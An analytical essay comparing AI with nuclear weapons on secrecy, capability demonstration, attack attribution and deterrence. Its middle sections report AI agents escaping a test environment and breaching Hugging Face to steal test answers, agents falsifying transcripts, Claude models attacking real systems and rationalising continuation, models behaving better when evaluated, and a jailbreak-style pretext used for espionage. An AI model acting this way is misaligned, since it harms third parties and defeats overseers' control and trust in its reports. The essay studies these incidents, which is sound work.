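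Evaluations also become less informative as models approach the highest possible score, because a much better model then scores only slightly higher. In the spring of 2026, some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes this partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap between the two models.

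Models also increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being evaluated, and this continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The study tested safe behavior, so it doesn't show that capability tests are off by a similar amount, but it suggests that a developer can misjudge its own model even with full access to it.

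### What rivals can see

Rivals can buy access to a released model and test it themselves. These tests give only a lower limit on the developer's capability, because developers use stronger models internally before releasing them. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a geometric conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that the public could not use the model. By August 1, according to Willison (2026), an internal version of OpenAI's next major model, Astra, had solved ten mathematical problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, more than a month later.

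By then OpenAI was already training a more capable model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that training began on August 28 and that by September 21 the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. If the company had not disclosed this, anyone who judged it by its products that month would have missed it.

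Some outsiders heard about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before it was published. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received messages on September 11 suggesting that OpenAI had proved the conjecture, a central problem in his field. He initially thought it was a joke. When more messages arrived, he and two students rushed out a 95-page paper with a weaker result of their own, which appeared on September 14, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI published its proof on October 6, 25 days after the first messages. An intelligence agency might learn more, but it would also have to decide which reports to believe.

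Secrecy of this kind can hide a large part of a lead. If one country's public models are six months ahead of another's, and it also waits three months longer to release new models, its real lead is nine months.

### Proofs that anyone can check

The proofs AI produced in 2026 are the closest thing it has had to a public test. One was of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and which concerns problems where many constraints have to hold at once. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution even slightly better than a standard method does, on the usual assumption that the hardest problems of this kind have no efficient solution. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for as long as Aaronson had known her, and that she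 found the AI's construction completely new and bizarre.

OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A skeptic can download the file and run the checker without trusting OpenAI or following the argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but this is far easier than checking the proof. The computer check is useful because, as Aaronson wrote the day after the release, almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs. Moshkovitz thought the paper was impossible to read without help from AI.

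Not every result came with such a certificate, and according to the collection's notes, some results without a Lean version could have problems (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of sign errors and corrected 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, so the errors hardly affect the evidence of mathematical ability.

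It is harder to say how much strategic power the proofs show. The Unique Games proof mostly shows what efficient algorithms cannot do, which gives no army a new weapon. Even the faster algorithms in the collection may have little practical value. Multiplying two n-digit numbers used to take about n log n steps, and the new method raises the log n factor to a power that Aaronson half-jokingly writes as 0.9999999999999. With that exponent, the saving for numbers with a trillion digits would be less than one part in a trillion.

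The proofs matter more as evidence of what else the same model might do. A system that can invent new constructions in dozens of fields could plausibly help with codebreaking or designing better AI. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answer. There is no such check for planning a military campaign or judging which experiment to run, so success in mathematics does not show that a model would succeed at either.

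The amount of computing used per result may be more revealing than any single theorem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If this is right, OpenAI could work on thousands of such problems at once. But the figure comes from the company, and the Lean checker cannot confirm it. A list of successes also doesn't show how often the model fails. Willison complained in August that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve, and the October release included statistics on attempts.

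### A jump in one hacking skill

Hacking ability has more obvious strategic value than mathematical ability, but is harder to demonstrate in public. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, most people had to rely on the company's account and a few outside tests. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what role humans had played in its results. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* instead calls on policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

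Epoch AI tried to settle the matter in a review published on June 11, collecting all the public evidence it could find. The review treated finding a software flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the earlier confusion arose because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, the first of which was close to GPT-5.5. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement, especially in multi-step simulated attacks.

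The evidence on discovering flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The new model may have caused the increase, but so may extra spending, since Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for defensive work under Project Glasswing. The May figure is about 3.6 times the 2025 level. If organizations had also spent 3.6 times as much on the search, they would have found no more flaws per dollar than before.

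Earlier models had shown signs of being good at finding software flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl may be an unusually hard case, and other organizations were more impressed. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

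It took two months and a lot of outside work to reach a mixed conclusion about one model in one field, whereas in 1949 a few weeks of chemical analysis showed that a bomb had exploded and when.

### Conceal or reveal

Governments may also choose not to demonstrate what their AI can do. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Unlike a new tank, a method of jamming a radio network may stop working once the enemy knows which weakness it uses. Such a method can't deter anyone while it is hidden. The enemy may not believe a claim made without a demonstration, but a demonstration lets the enemy prepare a defense.

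During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, as Green and Long (2017) recount in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain some of this ability.

Many scholars had concluded that states rarely gain from revealing secret military capabilities. Green and Long think that long peacetime competition changes the calculation, and a simple formula shows why. Suppose a secret capability would be worth V in a war, the chance of war is p, and a fraction r of the capability's value would survive disclosure. The expected loss from revealing it is p(1 − r)V, so revealing it makes sense if the political gain is larger. If r is 0.2, the expected loss is 4 percent of V when the chance of war is 5 percent, and 40 percent of V in a crisis where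 the chance of war is 50 percent.

Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if it could be duplicated and the adversary would be slow to respond. In 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

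A software flaw should usually be kept secret, because the software's maker can easily fix it once it is known. But the owner of a model that keeps finding new flaws can reveal one to demonstrate the model's capability, since the model can find others. The demonstration might still prompt a rival to search its own software with AI, which would make later flaws harder to find.

A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by feeding Soviet intelligence misleading technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach and adds that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly because its users never practice with it under realistic conditions. An AI model's mathematical proof is unusually well suited to this approach, because it can show a result that people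 had failed to reach for decades without revealing the model's weights or how the developer trained it.

Rivals who see a demonstration of general AI ability may have no countermeasure to prepare, but they learn what is possible and may work harder to match it. Stalin learned little from Hiroshima that his spies had not already told him, yet he greatly expanded his own program two weeks later. The leader in AI might have an even stronger reason to hide its progress if it feared sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* mentions deliberately making a project hard for rivals to understand as a possible, though risky, strategy for the United States.

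### Living without a clear signal

Rehman argues in the Modern War Institute essay that states competing over superintelligence are unlikely to have anything like the air filters that detected the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised Americans in 1957, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them again with its cheap models, yet governments often assume they will see a rival approaching the critical threshold. Neither side may be able to tell when a self-improving process has begun. Rehman expects people to accept only gradually that superintelligence exists, especially if it doesn't fit their idea of what intelligence looks like.

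A rival might still notice an AI takeoff in time to react. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China will watch American AI closely and would probably have enough time if the takeoff lasted months or years. But many influential people in China appear to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might misread accurate intelligence reports. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than tracking its development. A reply to Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a visible warning sign. That seems plausible if the project is large, but a data center running such research might look much like one serving customers.

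How certain a government can be about a rival's capability depends on the quality of its evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has a dangerous new capability, then receives a report that is three times as likely if the capability exists as if it doesn't. The probability rises to 25 percent, at which a leader can hardly justify an attack but can't safely ignore the danger. If the ratio were 1,000 instead of three, as it might be for a good radioactive sample, the probability would rise to 99 percent.

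Uncertainty about AI capability weakens deterrence because rivals may not believe that a state has a decisive capability. They may also attack a state that does not have one because they think it is close. But a government may hesitate to attack a rival when it is unsure what that rival can do. Israel has benefited from this kind of ambiguity about its nuclear weapons, though its rivals at least know what such weapons can do.

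The lack of a clear demonstration also affects what the public will support. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy came ten months after Hiroshima, when the public had seen what the bomb could do. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. The tests alarmed people who would never have read a report on nuclear strategy, and the protests that followed helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

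Warnings about AI capability have so far been benchmark scores, proofs that few people can read, and company statements that critics can dismiss as advertising. Governments have acted on some of them. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though Anthropic disputed how much danger the evidence showed. People may agree more readily after a visible disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a city's hospitals. Even then, they would have to establish whether AI made the attack possible or only helped with something skilled hackers could already do.

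## Finding out who is behind an attack

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the victim to identify it. Suppose an attack would be worth G to a state and retaliation would do it P in harm. Investigators can blame the wrong country, so the victim retaliates against the state with probability a if it is guilty and probability b if it is innocent. Attacking therefore adds (a − b)P to the punishment the state can expect, and the threat works if this is more than G. If the victim would blame the state whatever the evidence, a equals b, and holding back does not reduce the punishment the state can expect.

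Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that even a small chance of it may be enough to deter an attack. If P is 100 times G, a has to exceed b by only a little over 1 percentage point. But the victim's leaders must also be willing to carry out the threat. More severe punishment requires better attribution, and they would want to be very sure who attacked before destroying another country's cities.

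### Tracing a nuclear explosion

Missiles are fairly easy to trace. American satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars follow the missile's path, so the United States would know within minutes which country had fired a land-based missile. A missile from a submarine would be harder to trace, but few countries have submarines that can launch nuclear weapons.

A bomb that arrived by truck or ship would leave only debris, including some of its unused uranium or plutonium. Laboratories could measure the isotopes in that debris. The share of plutonium-240, for instance, rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so it is a clue to how the reactor was run. Investigators would then compare the results with samples and records of known stocks.

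Tracing nuclear material to its source depends on having good samples to compare it with. In 2005 American officials concluded that uranium found in Libya had come from North Korea, although they had no North Korean sample and relied partly on ruling out other sources. The Washington Post then reported that North Korea had sold the uranium to Pakistan, and that it went from there to Libya. A correct match can therefore identify who produced the material without showing who supplied it.

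*Nuclear Forensics: A Capability at Risk* (2010), a review by the US National Academies, found that American nuclear forensics capabilities were substantial but fragile, underfunded and in some respects deteriorating. There were too few skilled people, and they were spread too thinly across the national laboratories.

### The record on terrorism

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argued that a state could not escape retaliation by giving a bomb to terrorists. There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so they studied a decade of ordinary ones. Investigators had identified who was behind about three quarters of the attacks that killed at least 100 people, and 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally.

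Lieber and Press thought it would also be easy to trace the terrorist group to its sponsor. A government would entrust a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have only one or two state sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary of the research for policymakers, attributes past successes in identifying attackers to phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies, none of which depends on debris.

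In the data, investigators usually identify the group behind an attack, but the data don't measure how often they find a secret sponsor. Terrorists often claim responsibility for ordinary attacks, whereas a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would avoid doing so. Because the data cover only 37 attacks, the true rate of identifying the group could plausibly be as low as 86 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) was right to warn against complacency, because fear of retaliation does little to stop thieves from taking material that a government meant to keep.

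In *The Sham of All Fears*, an online discussion of Lieber and Press (2013), a reader suggested that a guilty state might blame the attack on a small, expendable part of its security forces. Press replied that no leader who feared retaliation would risk his country on the chance that his enemies would believe this. The excuse is more believable when the weapon is an AI system that can act without orders.

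### Four questions about an AI attack

After an attack in which AI did much of the work, investigators need to establish:

1. which machines carried it out;
2. which model controlled them;
3. who directed the model;
4. whether anyone intended the harm.

Hackers have long worked through other people's computers, so finding the machines used in an attack has never been enough to identify the attacker. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree. How certain investigators can be depends on their skill, time and money, and on how much their government wants to know.

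Hackers disabled computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted code that pointed to North Korea. American officials privately blamed Russia within weeks, but the United States did not charge six Russian military intelligence officers until October 2020.

AI makes some parts of tracing an attack harder. Investigators have often recognized hackers by their spelling mistakes or the code they reuse, and a model can write fresh code and fluent messages for each attack. Identifying the model does little to identify its user, since anyone can rent or download many of the best models.

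Uncertainty also accumulates across the four answers. If investigators are 90 percent sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are right, they are only about 66 percent sure of the whole account. A single intercepted order could answer several of the questions at once, so spies and informants would still matter.

### Spies who left a record with the provider

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the company could read the attackers' instructions. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude and spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. The users had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing defenses. They used it to target about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people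 chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic could tell from the requests in its logs which model was involved and whether anyone had intended the attack. It could also warn the victims. The logs were less useful for showing who the users worked for, because connecting a user to a government usually takes other intelligence. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state but published little of its evidence, so outsiders had to take that conclusion largely on trust.

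### An attack that nobody ordered

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions launched from many short-lived computing environments. The company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible and named no suspect.

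Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI development, later wrote that many experts had suspected a foreign government because the attack was so sophisticated. The journalist Claire Berlinski quotes this account. Neither Hugging Face's announcement nor OpenAI's first statement mentions such a suspicion, so the claim has little support.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were behind the attack. It had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards turned off. They had escaped from the test environment and gone looking for material at Hugging Face that would help them cheat.

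The companies found the source of the breach by comparing records. According to its technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI was alerted to unusual activity in a test. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

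By then nine days had passed since the models first got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late June a monitoring tool had led its staff to a similar test in which models were probing the internal network, and the staff decided not to stop the test. So a company can own the model, the servers and the logs and still not know that the model is attacking someone.

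Even with the logs, investigators took longer to establish the motive. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack and concluded that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions; Schneier (2026) quotes the reconstruction at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI then allowed independent researchers to read more than a thousand transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents, so investigators need to check such logs against other evidence.

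A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the attacker had run every destructive command to the company's cloud service only as a simulation, which he saw as a sign of caution. A careful spy might do the same, so this is weak evidence of innocence. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task. The agents therefore pursued the break-in deliberately, but no person is known to have wanted it.

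Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main American hacking law, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. The worm spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers, so a similar prosecution would be harder.

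Schneier also points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face's chief executive accepted within hours that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government would be much slower to accept that a rival had no malicious intent.

No nuclear weapon has ever exploded without an order, though governments have long feared that one might. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. The closest case to the AI intrusions came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a conventional missile into Pakistan. Pakistan tracked the missile and knew where it had come from, but India took two days to admit the mistake. The missile was unarmed and killed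 nobody, which made it easier for Pakistan not to retaliate.

### What a model's reasoning reveals

After searching its own records, Anthropic reported on July 30 three similar cases, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

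Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets by mistake, because they had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The clearest reason for doubt came from Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 systems installed it. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

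Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns. Anthropic called the behavior reckless but found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise.

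Anthropic could read the model's reasoning, rerun the attack with different evidence and examine activity inside the network, which no outside investigator can do, and it still changed its mind about what had happened. A foreign government would have to judge from the damage and the company's account. It would also know that such accidents happen, so a state that ordered an attack could more plausibly claim that it was an accident.

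### Diseases are harder to trace than hacking

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, killing five people. The letters contained slogans that suggested the sender was an Islamist terrorist, and some commentators suspected Iraq. Investigators spent years pursuing a former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and later received a settlement worth nearly $6 million.

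The FBI eventually got a better lead from genetics. The spores in the letters included several unusual mutations, and the FBI compared them with more than 1,000 laboratory samples of the same strain. Only eight samples had all four of the mutations the FBI tested for, and investigators traced those eight to one flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010. A year later, the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

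The anthrax investigation had advantages that a future one might lack. The letters showed that the outbreak was an attack, and the spores came from a strain that few laboratories held. A contagious virus could spread for weeks before anyone suspected an attack, and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began. If someone used AI to design a new virus, investigators might have no laboratory sample to compare it with.

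### Better records, and where they stop

The AI intrusions also give some reason to think that attackers can be identified. A provider's logs can contain the attacker's instructions, payment details and the model's written reasoning, which is far more than investigators could learn about a bomb's owner from its debris. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted in the eight months to August 2026, so this kind of evidence is becoming routine.

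AI helps investigators too. Hugging Face used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. In biology, Alley and colleagues (2020) trained a model that correctly identified which of more than 1,300 laboratories had engineered a piece of DNA 70 percent of the time. But they trained it on DNA that scientists had openly shared, and an attacker could avoid a known laboratory's style or imitate it.

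Other proposals would create more evidence before an attack. Chan and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), considered giving each agent an identifier that shows who is responsible for it, and keeping logs of what it does. Websites could then refuse agents without an identifier. Identifiers would work best against careless owners, because an attacker's agent could use a stolen one or pose as a person.

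Records also have to last until someone discovers the incident. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report certain serious incidents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill covers only events outside structured testing, so it would not have applied to the attack the bill's sponsors cited as an example.

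Most of these measures fail for open-weight models and stolen weights, because users leave no records with a provider and can delete their own logs and remove any identifier. Investigators might recognize an open-weight model from patterns in its behavior, but thousands of people could have downloaded it.

Some evidence would survive, because victims keep their own logs, attackers often rent servers or move money, and people talk. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' records from an outside system the agents had used as a base. If the same agents had run on an open-weight model on someone's own computer, Hugging Face would still have had its record of 17,000 events, but no company like OpenAI could have come forward with a matching set of credentials.

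### Threats that stay credible

How sure a government needs to be depends on how it plans to respond. If punishing the guilty brings a benefit B and punishing the innocent does harm C, it should act only when the probability of guilt is above C/(B + C). For sanctions, the benefit and harm might be about equal, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. If an airstrike on the wrong country would do 19 times as much harm as hitting the right one would do good, the threshold is 95 percent. The investigators who were 66 percent sure of their whole account could justify the sanctions but not the airstrike.

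A state that deliberately uses AI to kill many people therefore still faces a credible threat of serious retaliation. The victim would use every source it had to identify the attacker, and Lieber and Press give good reason to expect that it would usually succeed if the attacker was a known group. The investigation could take months without weakening the threat, as long as the victim could still retaliate afterward.

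A threat to strike back militarily within hours is much less credible, unless the victim has direct evidence, such as an intercepted order. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed more than a week to solve the case, although both wanted to solve it and neither was trying to deceive the other. Tracing a biological attack could take years. A state trying to trace the sabotage of its own AI projects would face similar delays.

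Governments don't always need to find out who ordered an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack. A government could announce that it would hold a rival responsible for any attack by models the rival's companies run, even if nobody intended it. If the attack was an accident, a threat to demand compensation would be more believable than a threat to bomb, and the rival could reduce the amount by admitting the mistake quickly and sharing its logs. Being held responsible would give governments a reason to make their companies contain their models.

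The same declaration would work badly for open-weight models. If Washington held Beijing responsible for every attack that used a Chinese open model, Beijing's punishment would depend mostly on what strangers did with the models. The policy might discourage China from publishing models, but it would give Beijing little extra reason not to order an attack. The realistic threat against the strangers is arrest, which will not deter people who expect to die or who live where no one will arrest them.

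## Likenesses that critics of the comparison understate

Part of the contrast between AI and nuclear weapons comes from comparing a young technology with a mature one. By 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union had secure second strikes, a well-developed theory of deterrence and more than twenty years of experience with arms control treaties. Critics often treat AI's lack of anything comparable as a difference between the two technologies, but nuclear weapons had none of these things in 1945 either.

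### Four years of monopoly

The United States had few bombs during its monopoly, from July 1945 to August 1949. The table shows the official count from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) next to a higher series from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Official count | Higher series | Official explosive power (megatons) |
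|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The official count is probably more reliable, because the departments responsible for the weapons took it from their own records. Few people knew the number at the time. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, complained that hardly anyone could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

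The bombs were also hard to use. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behavior in these years, until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry them. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. In 303 practice runs, about half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a bomb like Hiroshima's to be effective.

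American diplomats got few concessions from the nuclear monopoly. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Molotov joked back to show that the threat would not work. The Soviet Union later rejected the Baruch Plan, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

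But Moscow was also cautious. It withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946, dropped its demands on Turkey, and accepted defeat in Berlin when an airlift kept the city supplied. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this partly to fear of American bombs, but concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons for caution, since their country had just lost some 27 million people in the war. The monopoly probably limited the risks Moscow would take, but it did not let Washington control what Moscow did.

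A government that wants to reach AGI first for leverage should therefore ask what it would do with the lead. The parallel with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because the leader in AI could run thousands of copies of its model at once instead of taking years to build a stockpile. But it would still need plans, equipment and trained people to turn the model's abilities into power over a rival, unless the AI could do most of that work too.

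### Which years to compare

AI today may have more in common with nuclear technology between 1939 and 1950 than with the arsenals of the later Cold War. In 1939 physicists knew that splitting uranium released energy, but not whether anyone could build a bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr thought it would require turning a whole country into a factory. When he saw the Manhattan Project, he reportedly told a colleague that the Americans had done just that, according to Wellerstein (2013) in *The price of the Manhattan Project*. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) chose to draw lessons from 1944 to 1951 because people were then first working out how to control nuclear technology.

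Nuclear strategy took much longer to develop than the bomb. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that Henry Kissinger was still explaining in 1957 why a threat of all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. The superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, calls the size of the arsenal arbitrary and attributes it partly to rivalry between the armed services. In the 1950s one general told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons.

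A critic writing in 1950 could have said much the same about nuclear weapons as critics now say about AI. Experts had failed to predict how quickly the technology would spread, and governments had no working agreement to control it. AI's fast and uncertain development, which Hatz lists among the usual objections to the analogy, is therefore a likeness if the comparison is with the 1940s.

Many people expected atomic energy to transform civilian life, just as many now expect AI to. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to develop a nuclear-powered airplane. Ferguson notes that the world now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors. The contrast between nuclear technology as a narrow weapon and AI as a general-purpose technology is therefore partly a product of hindsight. But in 1946 the civilian benefits of atomic energy were mostly a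 hope, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

Comparing AGI with the bomb of the 1940s still leaves other differences. A bomb was as hard to copy in 1945 as in 1985, and its explosion was as hard to mistake for anything else. Nuclear weapons also began without treaties or settled doctrine, so AI's current lack of them doesn't make it ungovernable. This precedent doesn't guarantee that workable ones will follow, but it does give governments a reason to start early. In Hatz's summary of Zaidi and Dafoe's work, radical proposals for controlling the bomb got a serious hearing for only a few years, before the Cold War set in.

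### Races against a guess

The United States started its bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany was not close to building one. Wellerstein explains that German scientists understood much of the physics, but that the country never began the industrial effort needed to make fissile material. An American intelligence mission found strong evidence of this in November 1944, yet the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because there was no German bomb to race against, but almost everyone else stayed.

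In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 long-range missile launchers, fewer than the United States already had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to Norris, the general in charge of the bomber force had suggested 10,000 to Kennedy.

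American officials made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates in three months of 1945, the longest being 15 to 20 years, but the Soviet Union needed four. Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more secret information tended to make less accurate predictions. Groves knew, for instance, that the United States had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but he did not foresee how far Stalin would force a ruined economy to put the bomb first. Many others predicted that the bomb would take five years, and several years later some still thought it was five years away.

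Gordin thinks AGI forecasters could make the same mistakes, because companies keep secrets much as governments did and forecasters often don't make clear what they are predicting. Similarly, in 1945 "having a bomb" could mean understanding the physics, testing a device or building a usable arsenal.

Governments may also be misreading each other's AI plans. If Delaney is right that many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, Americans who want to beat China to it may be racing an opponent with different goals. Ferguson worries about Chinese fears. He thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the 2026 war against Iran, but almost certainly alarmed America's adversaries too.

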